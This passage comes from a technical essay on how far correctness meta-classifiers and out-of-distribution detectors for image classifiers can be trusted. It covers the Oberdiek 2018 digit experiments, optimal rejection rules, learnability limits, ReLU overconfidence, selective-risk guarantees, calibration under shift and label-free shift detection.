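| Entropy | 95.56% (probable misprint) | 60.36% | 86.07% | 42.46% |
| Plain regression | 31.27% | 57.72% | 62.90% | 46.43% |
| LASSO | 36.27% | 64.04% | 91.18% | 48.38% |
| Ridge | 38.17% | 61.92% | 82.95% | 47.30% |
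| Elastic net | 38.71% | 63.43% | 79.56% | 45.03% |

LASSO gained 5 points over the MSP on letters, 14 on photographs and 8 on uniform noise. Oberdiek and colleagues took such gains as a sign of better generalisation. But replacing the MSP with entropy, which needs no training, gains 9 of the 14 points on photographs. LASSO's gains over entropy are between 4 and 6 points. The benefit is real on letters and photographs, but the figures for noise vary so much between CNNs that the gain there is uncertain.

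The entropy figure of 95.56% for misclassified digits is almost certainly wrong. Oberdiek and colleagues print it in their results for single features and again beside the regressions, but print 35.83% beside the neural network. The AUROC is 97.74% in all three places. The lower value fits much better with the MSP's 40%, because entropy and the MSP rank digits in nearly the same order. The gradient features also have values around 95.3% in the same column, and a 9 printed in place of a 3 would explain all of them. If 95.56% were right, entropy would find misread digits almost perfectly and far outperform every trained meta-classifier, none of which reached 40%. With the corrected value, LASSO and entropy are about equal.

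A similar slip probably affects the MSP on notMNIST. Its printed AUPR-Out is 14.59%, while entropy has 74.86% with almost the same AUROC.

Plain regression is the exception among the four. On photographs its average AUROC was 80%, close to the neural network's 81%, but it varied widely between CNNs. The standard error over ten CNNs was 5.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 points. Since no AUROC can exceed 100%, a spread that wide around an average of 80% means at least one of the ten must have been below 70%. LASSO's standard deviation on the same photographs was about 0.1 points.

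The neural network's failure is harder to blame on its flexibility because plain regression, which can only form a weighted sum of the features, did just as badly on photographs. The network also had a mild penalty on its weights, so regularisation alone wasn't enough to prevent the failure. More likely, both models gave substantial weight to features that helped a little on the validation digits but behaved very differently on photographs. LASSO may have relied mostly on entropy, since its results are close to entropy's on every set, but Oberdiek and colleagues don't report the weights it learned.

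It would be useful to know how LASSO performed on normal noise, where the network did worst. Without that figure, the evidence that regularised regression is safe covers only three OOD sets, and the network's results on the two kinds of noise show that a small difference in the images can change performance a lot.

### How much the digit scores revealed

A developer with access only to digits would have had some warning. Plain regression and the neural network each had an AUROC of about 95% on test digits, three points below the MSP. A developer who required a trained model to beat the MSP would have rejected both before testing them on letters or photographs. The same models did badly on both digits and OOD images, which suggests that ID results have some value.

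The digit scores are a poor guide to how badly the network will do on other data. It trailed entropy by three points on digits, but by 18 on photographs and 38 on normal noise. On Omniglot it scored 94.4%, almost the same as its 94.6% on digits. Nothing in the digit results indicated that its score would hold up on Omniglot but fall sharply on normal noise.

They also don't show how much performance depends on the particular CNN. Plain regression's AUROC on misclassified digits had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the ten CNNs, so a developer who repeated the procedure a few times would have found the AUROC fairly stable. On photographs, the same ten models had the 17-point spread.

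Even among the three regularised regressions, a developer relying on the digit scores would have chosen the wrong one. Their AUROCs on digits were nearly identical, so the natural tie-breaker is AUPR-Out. The elastic net scored highest on it, followed by ridge and then LASSO. On photographs the order was reversed, with LASSO almost 12 points ahead of the elastic net. The elastic net's lead over ridge on digits is too small to be meaningful, but LASSO trailed on digits and led on photographs by margins well outside the standard errors.

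Training on ID data alone therefore doesn't always fail. In this experiment, a strongly regularised regression trained that way did well on the sets it was tested on. Oberdiek and colleagues concluded only that meta-classifiers trained on digits alone usually don't perform equally well on all unknown concepts, so they added a few OOD images to the training set. Five years later, Oberdiek still considered a trained meta-classifier the most direct way to combine several gradient features, but he thought that choosing the right OOD data to train it on "seems to be impossible", because the possibilities are practically infinite. He went back to a single feature for the numerical results in his dissertation.

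## Why does in-distribution data leave the answer on other inputs undetermined?

A correctness meta-classifier estimates a conditional probability. If m stands for an image's features, such as its entropy and gradient norms, the meta-classifier estimates

P(prediction is correct | features = m)

under the in-distribution (ID) distribution. This is the share of ID images with features m that the CNN classifies correctly. Validation data give a good estimate of it where ID images are common. Where no ID image has features near m, there is no share to estimate, and the ID distribution leaves the probability undefined.

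The fitted meta-classifier still returns a number for inputs whose features are unlike those of the validation images. Fitting compares its output with the correct-or-incorrect labels only at the validation images' features, so two models that agree at those points fit equally well, however much they differ elsewhere. The output elsewhere depends on the form of the model. Logistic regression extends its weighted sum linearly, while boosted decision trees return constant values beyond their last split. More validation images from the same distribution don't help, because they have features in the same regions.

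### Two rules that agree on every digit

An invented illustration shows how far apart two equally good models can be. Suppose that on ID images the gradient norm G always equals 10 times the entropy E. Two logistic regressions have these weighted sums, or logits:

- Rule A: 5 − 10E
- Rule B: 5 + 10E − 2G

Replacing G with 10E turns rule B into 5 + 10E − 20E, which is rule A. The two rules therefore give the same probability for every ID image, and no ID test set can show which is better. On an out-of-distribution (OOD) image with E = 0.8 and G = 2, they disagree almost completely:

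| Image | E | G | Rule A: logit and P(correct) | Rule B: logit and P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.1 | 1 | 4, or 98% | 4, or 98% |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.8 | 8 | −3, or 5% | −3, or 5% |
| OOD image | 0.8 | 2 | −3, or 5% | 9, or 99.99% |

Such an image could plausibly exist. An image that activates the CNN's filters only weakly can have both high entropy and a small gradient, like the uncertain input in the earlier gradient example.

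Both rules compute the logit as 5 − 10E + k(10E − G), with k = 0 for rule A and k = 2 for rule B. Any value of k gives the same logit on every ID image, because 10E − G is zero there, so ID data cannot determine k. On the OOD image, 10E − G is 6 and the logit is −3 + 6k, so depending on k the rule can give any probability between 0% and 100%.

With real features, G would only approximately equal 10E. The regression could then estimate k from the small deviations, but with a few hundred errors the estimate would mostly reflect chance. It could change a lot from one CNN to the next without much effect on digits.

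Regularisation narrows the choice by penalising large weights. If a developer first rescales the two features to vary by the same amount, ridge regression favours k = 0.5, which gives a 50% probability that the CNN is right about the OOD image. LASSO penalises all values of k from 0 to 1 equally, so its answer could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Both penalties work against rule B, which needs two large weights that nearly cancel out. This may be one reason why the regularised regressions did so much better than the plain one on photographs in 2018, but it is untested.

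LASSO's preference for small weights doesn't necessarily lead to safe answers. Without rescaling, LASSO would set k = 1, because a weight of −1 on G has the same effect on ID images as a weight of −10 on E. The resulting rule, 5 − G, would give a 95% probability that the CNN is correct on the OOD image.

### The best rule for rejecting predictions

Even a perfect estimate of the ID error probability would give a system only part of what it needs to decide which predictions to reject. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible rule for a classifier that receives a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and may decline to predict. They counted every accepted OOD input as a mistake, which matches new-class shift.

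Their rule depends on two costs. Rejecting an ID input costs c_in, and accepting an OOD input costs c_out. Accepting a wrong prediction on an ID input costs the remainder, 1 − c_in − c_out. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of an input x under the two distributions, and let e(x) be the probability that the best classifier is wrong about x if x is ID. The expected costs at x are then:

- accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) × p_in(x) + c_out × p_out(x)
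- reject: c_in × p_in(x)

Rejecting is better when the cost of accepting is higher. Dividing both lines by p_in(x) gives the rule, which is to reject x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

The left side is a weighted sum of the ID error probability and the density ratio, which measures how much more likely x is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution.

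Suppose both costs are 0.2 and the top class has a 99% probability of being right if the input is ID, so e(x) is 0.01. At a density ratio of 0.1, the left side is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.026. This is below 0.2, so the rule accepts the prediction. At a ratio of 5, the left side is 1.006, so the rule rejects the prediction even though the confidence is still 99%. Where p_in(x) is zero, the rule always rejects, whatever the classifier's output.

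If c_out is zero, the rule depends only on the error probability and becomes Chow's rule, the classical way to reject uncertain predictions. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule depends only on the density ratio and becomes a pure OOD detector. A correctness meta-classifier has to both reject uncertain predictions and detect OOD inputs.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the same kind of rule from three definitions of the best classifier. One assigns a penalty to each outcome, another limits how many ID and OOD inputs the system accepts, and a third sets minimum precision and recall. In all three, the best score is the expected ID loss plus a multiple of the density ratio.

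Their cost-based version also shows how the rule depends on π, the share of inputs that are OOD. If accepting an OOD input costs 1 and correctly rejecting one costs nothing, the score is

e(x) + π / (1 − π) × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

and the rule rejects x when this exceeds the cost of rejecting an ID input. The example above corresponds to π = 25% and a rejection cost of 1/3. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the same image with a density ratio of 5 has a score of about 0.06, so the rule accepts it. The ratio would have to exceed 32 before rejection was worthwhile.

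Correct-or-incorrect marks on ID images help estimate only e(x) in this formula. The images contain information about p_in(x), but a standard correctness meta-classifier models only how often predictions with given input features are right, not how common those features are. p_out(x) and π describe inputs that the developer hasn't collected. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle, and one of their methods replaces the missing ratio with a score from an existing OOD detector.

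Franc and colleagues compared detectors with and without the density ratio on synthetic data, where they knew the ID and OOD distributions. They required each detector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A detector that used only the error probability could not meet these limits at any threshold. One that used only the density ratio could, with an error rate of 15.7% among accepted ID inputs. Combining the two lowered that rate to 13.3%.

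A method can use a density ratio and still omit the one that matters here. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) compares the ID distribution with an "idealized" version that gives more weight to inputs on which the classifier does well. In the simplest case, the ratio is proportional to exp(−expected loss / λ), where λ is a constant. This ratio falls as the expected loss rises, so thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding the expected loss. With an ideal classifier, this recovers Chow's rule.

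### A digit reader that never saw a 9

In some cases the best rule rejects a prediction with a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) and accepts one with a low MSP. Narasimhan and colleagues show this for a classifier whose training data omit one class.

Take a digit reader trained only on the digits 0 to 8, and suppose its softmax output is exactly right for those nine classes. It has no output for "9", so it divides that digit's share of the probability among the others in proportion. In symbols, for every known class k,

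P_in(k | x) = P(k | x) / [1 − P(9 | x)]

where P is the true probability over all ten digits. A high probability of a 9 makes the denominator small and so inflates the known classes. Two invented images show the effect:

| | P(4) | P(7) | P(9) | MSP over known digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a 9 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Either a 4 or a 7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 53% |

The aim here is only to detect the unseen class, so mistakes between known digits don't count. If one image in ten shows a 9 and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule rejects images whose probability of being a 9 is above 10%. It therefore rejects the image with an MSP of 95% and accepts the one with an MSP of 53%. No cut-off on the MSP can do that, because any cut-off that rejects the first image also rejects the second.

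In Narasimhan and colleagues' Lemma 3.2, the best rule rejects an input when its MSP is *above* a threshold, the reverse of the usual practice. But that threshold is different for every input, and calculating it requires the true probabilities over all classes, including the unseen one, so the lemma isn't a reason to distrust confident predictions in general. On the benchmarks described earlier, OOD inputs usually had lower MSPs than correctly classified ones.

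In the paper's simplest example, an image is equally likely to be any of the nine known digits. The softmax output is then 1/9 for each of them, whether the probability of a 9 is 1% or 99%. Any function of the softmax output, including the MSP and entropy, has the same value in both cases, so a meta-classifier that uses only such features cannot distinguish them.

### Limits on learning to detect OOD inputs

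In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when an algorithm can recover the missing information from ID data. They consider collections of pairs, each with one ID distribution and one OOD distribution. They call OOD detection learnable for a collection if a single algorithm, given only ID samples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every pair in it as the sample grows.

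Their results apply to meta-classifiers indirectly. Under new-class shift, the CNN misclassifies every OOD input, so a meta-classifier that reliably predicted errors on any input would also flag every OOD input. If no algorithm can flag every OOD input for some collection of distributions, then no meta-classifier trained on ID data can reliably predict the CNN's errors for that collection.

Learning can fail when the ID and OOD distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either. Let α be the weight on OOD mistakes and 1 − α the weight on ID mistakes, so that a rule's total risk is

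(1 − α) × ID risk + α × OOD risk

ID data contains no information about α, so an algorithm trained only on that data produces the same rule for every α, and the risk of that rule plotted against α is a straight line. Suppose the available rules include one with no ID risk and one with no OOD risk. The best possible risk is then zero at α = 0 and approaches zero as α approaches 1, but it is positive in between because every rule gets some of the overlapping inputs wrong. A straight line that is zero at both ends is zero everywhere, so it can't match this curve. Therefore, no algorithm can succeed on the collection of all possible pairs unless its available rules are trivial.

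Fang and colleagues' second impossibility result shows that ruling out overlap between the distributions isn't enough to make learning possible. It applies to models of limited capacity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. For fully connected networks, learning over all non-overlapping pairs of distributions is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images satisfy the first condition, but this helps little because there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades.

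These results use risk, which depends on a yes-or-no decision. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs and doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. ID data can therefore be insufficient even for ranking inputs correctly.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about what extra assumptions can achieve, but they first strengthen the negative result. Without further assumptions, OOD detection isn't learnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, the algorithm may use any rule, and the required sample size may vary from one pair of distributions to another. This is because any finite ID sample is consistent with infinitely many such pairs, and a point that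 is ID under one pair can be OOD under another.

They then show that OOD detection becomes learnable if the ID and OOD distributions are at least a known distance τ apart. Their algorithm considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the sample and accepts an input only if none of those pairs makes it OOD. With a gap of τ, it accepts inputs within τ of a training example, since nothing that close could be OOD. Learning is also possible for non-overlapping distributions if either the ID or the OOD densities are smooth enough. Under either assumption, if the region containing the ID data also has a limited diameter, one sample size is enough for all pairs.

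Fang and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style, but may not be when the two are similar. For a digit reader, photographs are therefore a more promising case than letters. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

A meta-classifier trained in the usual way doesn't automatically benefit from the positive results. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm uses the gap explicitly, but a logistic regression fitted to correct-or-incorrect marks has no term for distance from the training data. The gap must also exist in the features the meta-classifier receives. An image can be far from every digit in pixel space and still have the same entropy and gradient norm as a clearly written 7.

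### Confidence far from the training data

Common CNNs can cause this kind of collapse. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) become almost certain of some class as an input moves far enough away in almost any direction. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Oberdiek and colleagues used leaky ReLUs in their 2018 CNNs.

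The proof relies on the fact that such a network is linear in pieces. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Hein and colleagues take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number s. Since there are only finitely many regions, sx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

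z(k) = s × slope(k) + constant(k)

If one class has a larger slope than the others, its lead grows in proportion to s, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For two classes with equal constants and slopes that differ by 1, the top probability is 73% at s = 1, 99.3% at s = 5 and 99.995% at s = 10. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

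Along such a path the MSP approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. The gradient norms don't help either. The last layer's norm is ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖, and while the length of h grows at most in proportion to s, the output term shrinks exponentially. Their product therefore approaches 0. Gradients in earlier layers also contain the output term, multiplied by quantities that grow no faster than in proportion to s, so they vanish too. By all these measures, the input eventually looks like an extremely easy one. (Skewness and kurtosis are exceptions, because they don't depend on the gradient's overall size.)

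Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify these inputs as OOD.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which don't behave this way. The logits of a radial basis function network are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the network gives each class about the same probability.

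Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled indefinitely. The theorem doesn't explain, for example, the 2018 results on noise, where entropy alone still worked fairly well.

It may be more relevant to the meta-classifier itself. The small neural network of 2018 also used ReLUs, and its gradient features can take values far outside their range on validation digits. If the values are far enough outside, the network becomes almost certain that the CNN's prediction is right or almost certain that it is wrong. Which one depends on slopes that the digits may barely constrain, as with k in the earlier example.

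### When ID errors are a good guide

Training on ID data alone can still work if OOD inputs resemble ID errors in feature space. More precisely, the optimal rule scores each input by its ID error probability plus a multiple of the density ratio. If the ratio depends only on the ID error probability and never falls as that probability rises, the score increases with the ID error probability, so ranking inputs by that probability alone gives the best possible order.

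The invented figures below compare a case where the assumption holds with one where it fails. The meta-classifier uses only entropy, and the density ratio for each entropy band is the share of OOD images in that band divided by the share of ID images in it.

| Entropy | Share of ID images | ID error rate | OOD images that resemble errors: share and ratio | OOD images that resemble correct cases: share and ratio |
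|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 19%, ratio 0.2 | 95%, ratio 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | 20%, ratio 5 | 2%, ratio 0.5 |
| High | 1% | 40% | 61%, ratio 61 | 3%, ratio 3 |

When OOD images resemble errors, the ratio rises with the error rate, so a meta-classifier trained on ID data ranks the three bands correctly. In the other case, most OOD images have low entropy. If the weight on the ratio is 1/3, as in the earlier example with costs of 0.2, the scores from low to high entropy are 0.33, 0.22 and 1.40. The medium band is now the safest, but a meta-classifier trained on ID data still ranks the low band as safest.

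In 2018, Oberdiek and colleagues tested a related hypothesis, that inputs outside the known classes have statistically different entropy or gradient levels from correctly classified ones. They found such differences for letters, photographs and noise. But a difference from correct cases isn't enough when a meta-classifier combines several features. The OOD image in the illustration, with E = 0.8 and G = 2, differs from every correct digit and every misread one, so the meta-classifier has no examples showing whether that combination indicates a right or wrong prediction.

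The assumption is most plausible when OOD inputs confuse the CNN for the same reason that difficult ID inputs do. A digit may be hard to read because it combines strokes from two classes, which spreads the probability between them. A letter B partly resembles an 8, a 3 and a 6, so it may also spread the probability across classes. The assumption is least plausible for inputs that strongly activate a single class, such as a letter O that the CNN reads as a zero.

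Covariate shift requires a different assumption, because the CNN can still be correct on a dim photograph of a 7. The meta-classifier's estimates are reliable on such inputs only if the relationship between features and correctness stays the same. If the CNN is right on 90% of ordinary digits with an entropy of 0.3 but only 60% of dim digits with that entropy, the meta-classifier will be overconfident on the dim ones.

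The O read as a zero is a harder problem than the unfamiliar combination of features. Training on examples of OOD inputs could settle how to treat E = 0.8 and G = 2, because no ID image has those values. But if an O and a correctly read zero have identical features, any meta-classifier must give them the same score, whatever its training data. If a fifth of OOD inputs had features distributed exactly like those of correctly classified digits, the AUROC against those digits could not exceed 90%, because the meta-classifier would rank pairs involving that fifth correctly only half the time.

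Only additional features can separate such inputs, but they also give an OOD image more room to fall where the meta-classifier has no data. With entropy alone there is little such room, because entropy always lies between 0 and 1 and a reasonably large set of digits probably covers most of that range. Thirty features allow many more combinations of values that never occur among digits.

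## What does a threshold set on validation data promise once unseen inputs arrive?

To use a meta-classifier, a developer chooses a threshold on its output. The system accepts the CNN's predictions that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a person or a fallback, such as a slower model. The developer can count how many wrong predictions a given threshold accepts on labelled validation data.

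As an illustration, suppose a CNN classifies 9,500 of 10,000 in-distribution (ID) inputs correctly, and the threshold accepts 95% of these and 30% of the 500 errors:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,025 | 150 | 9,175 |
| Sent to a person | 475 | 350 | 825 |

Of the accepted predictions, 1.6% are wrong, compared with 5% without the meta-classifier. But a person has to check 825 predictions, more than half of which are right.

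Now suppose 2,500 inputs from new classes arrive as well. The CNN gets all of them wrong, so each one that passes the threshold adds an error. If N new-class inputs arrive and a share s of them pass, the error rate among accepted predictions is

(150 + sN) / (9,175 + sN)

| New-class inputs | None pass | 40% pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 2,500 | 1.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% |
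| 10,000 | 1.6% | 31.5% | 52.9% |

The validation data provide the 150 and the 9,175 but no information about s or N. A developer might guess that new-class inputs pass as often as ID errors do, which would make s 30% and the error rate 9.1% with 2,500 new-class inputs. That guess relies on the assumption that new-class inputs resemble ID errors. Even 35 accepted new-class inputs, 1.4% of the 2,500, raise the error rate above 2%.

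Raising the threshold can only lower s. Validation data show how many correct predictions would then go to a person unnecessarily, but not how much s would fall.

### A guarantee for accepted predictions

Even for ID inputs, 1.6% is an estimate from a finite sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to turn such an estimate into a guarantee for selective classifiers, which may answer "don't know". A classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. The developer picks a target risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

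The method needs a labelled sample of m inputs, sorted by confidence. It starts with a threshold in the middle of the list and counts the n accepted inputs and the e errors among them. It then finds the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely, by solving

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k, summed over j from 0 to e

The left side is the probability of at most e errors in n independent predictions, each wrong with probability b. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. It halves the list each time, so it tries about k = log₂ m thresholds. Dividing δ by k accounts for each attempt being another chance to get a misleadingly good result.

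With the 10,000 ID inputs as the labelled sample and δ set to 0.1%, the threshold in the illustration gives k = 14 and b ≈ 2.2%. With a probability of at least 99.9%, the true error rate among accepted predictions is at most 2.2%. That probability is over random draws of the sample, so if a thousand developers each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, on average at most one would have a true error rate above their bound. The bound applies only to the average over accepted predictions, so the error rate may be much higher for some kinds of input.

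The proof doesn't depend on what the confidence scores mean, so the guarantee applies to both the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and a meta-classifier's output. Poor scores reduce coverage or leave the bound far from the target, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. The labelled sample must be separate from the images used to train the meta-classifier.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with the MSP. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier accepted 79% of the second set and misclassified 0.92% of those images. On CIFAR-100, with a 2% target, it accepted only 21%. In all their experiments, including on ImageNet, the error rate on the second set stayed within the bound.

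Those two sets came from a random split of one dataset, so they followed the same distribution, as the theorem requires. The calculation of b assumes that errors on accepted inputs, past or future, occur independently and with the same fixed probability. But an accepted input from a new class is always an error. When 40% of the new-class inputs are accepted, the error rate of 11.3% is about five times the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only inputs from the sample's distribution. A larger ID sample would bring the bound closer to 1.6% but wouldn't change the 11.3% error rate.

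For some shifts, a developer can correct the estimate by weighting validation inputs by a density ratio. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this under covariate shift: the label probabilities for a given input must stay the same, and the original data must cover every kind of input that arrives. Data containing only digits fails the second condition when letters arrive, whatever weights the developer uses.

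### Why calibration doesn't carry over

A meta-classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the CNN predictions it scores at 0.9 are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. To improve calibration, they often use temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out labelled data.

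Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the scores. If the meta-classifier in the illustration is calibrated on accepted ID predictions, their average score is 98.4%, matching the share that are correct. If 1,000 new-class inputs then pass the threshold with the same average score, the overall average is still 98.4%, but only 9,025 of the 10,175 accepted predictions are correct, or 88.7%. The meta-classifier is now overconfident by almost 10 points, although its scores for the ID inputs have not changed.

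Temperature scaling can't help separate the two groups. It divides the meta-classifier's logit by a positive constant, which keeps all inputs in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores accepts the same inputs as some threshold on the old ones.

Most calibration experiments test the base classifier's own confidence under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), that comparison showed that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial classifiers with temperature scaling fitted on clean images. Scaling barely changed one model's ECE on images with moderately severe cloud, which was 0.400 before and 0.403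 after.

Calibrating on ID data can also worsen calibration on shifted data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) fitted several calibration methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on 95 sets of artificially corrupted photographs and two sets of natural ones. On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the ECE of EVA, a recent network based on transformers instead of convolutions, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

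This happens because these newer networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and their underconfidence partly offsets that rise until calibration on ordinary photographs removes it. ResNet, an older CNN, was already overconfident, and calibration still helped it on both natural sets, though less on the harder one. ID calibration is therefore not always harmful under shift, but ID results alone aren't enough to tell whether it will help or harm a given network.

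Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, added some out-of-distribution (OOD) images to the calibration data. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner or hospital. The added images were photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, and amounted to about a tenth of the in-distribution (ID) calibration set. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks but often made ID calibration worse. A likely reason is that the textures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. For ensembles, which average several networks, the textures often made calibration under shift worse.

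### What unlabelled inputs reveal

Once a system is running, the developer has a steady supply of inputs without labels. The simplest thing to watch is the share of inputs that the threshold rejects, which is 8.25% for the ID inputs in the illustration. With 2,500 new-class inputs added, it changes as follows:

| New-class inputs that pass | Share of all inputs rejected | Error rate among accepted predictions |
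|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| All | 6.6% | 22.7% |

The rejection rate rises most when the threshold catches every new-class input, so none of them does harm. It falls below normal when they all get through. If about 92% get through, the same share as for in-distribution inputs, the rejection rate doesn't change, yet 21% of accepted predictions are wrong. People who review rejected inputs miss these errors too, because they never see the new-class inputs that the threshold accepted.

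Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use a different signal. As the two rules in the earlier digit example showed, models that agree on ID data can disagree elsewhere. Their method, D3M, raises an alarm when such disagreement is unusually high:

1. Train the base classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the logits for each input instead of a single set of logits. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
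2. Take a batch of held-out ID inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from these distributions. For each set, calculate the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the classifier, and record the largest share.
3. Repeat the second step for 1,000 ID batches to find the normal range of this maximum.
4. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, and raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the ID values.

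About one unshifted batch in ten therefore causes a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often D3M detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One was between hospitals' records of heart patients. Another was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected in nearly the same way. The last was between hospitals' tissue slides in a dataset called Camelyon17. The detection rates were:

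| Inputs per batch | Heart patients | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 inputs the alarm was almost always right, but with 10 or 20 it missed more than half the batches on two of the three datasets. The results for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs at 50 inputs. An older method, Detectron, detected 83% of 50-input CIFAR-10.1 batches, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune a network during deployment.

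A good alarm should also not go off when a shift leaves the model's performance intact. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance barely changed on patients admitted in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

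These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected deterioration, which a developer can't do before the shift has happened. They also discarded runs with a false alarm rate of 10% or more on fresh ID data. (A developer could do the same, since that check needs no shifted data.)

The experiments also didn't include new classes. D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that there are two classes and that each input has a correct label that stays the same after deployment. Even then, D3M can't reliably detect some harmful shifts. If the alternative models that fit the ID data disagree with the classifier no more on the new inputs than on ID inputs, D3M detects the shift at a rate on the order of its false alarm rate, however large the batch. Something similar could happen with a letter O if every plausible digit classifier labels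 it a zero.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

An alarm does not show how many predictions are wrong, but several methods estimate that number from unlabelled data. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation inputs above it equals the classifier's validation accuracy. The share of new inputs above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy on them. In the illustration, 9,500 of the 10,000 ID inputs would be above the threshold. If all 2,500 new-class inputs were above it too, the estimated accuracy would be 96%, while the CNN's true accuracy would be 76%.

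*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

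Nine methods were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kind of data researchers had mostly tested them on. None was effective on iWildCam and TerraInc, two sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On three datasets used to test models on the subgroup where they do worst, at most one method was effective. In one of these, CelebA, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to such misleading associations. When they split another dataset by class, with no such association, the methods they tried worked much better.

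Average thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 on corrupted CIFAR-10 but only 0.05 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. For a method based on how often models agree, the correlation fell from 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 to −0.64 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank worse models higher. D3M also relies on disagreement, and it detected 89% of shifted batches of only ten inputs on Camelyon17. The two methods differ in detail, but the contrast suggests that detecting a harmful change can be much easier than judging how well a model performs after it.

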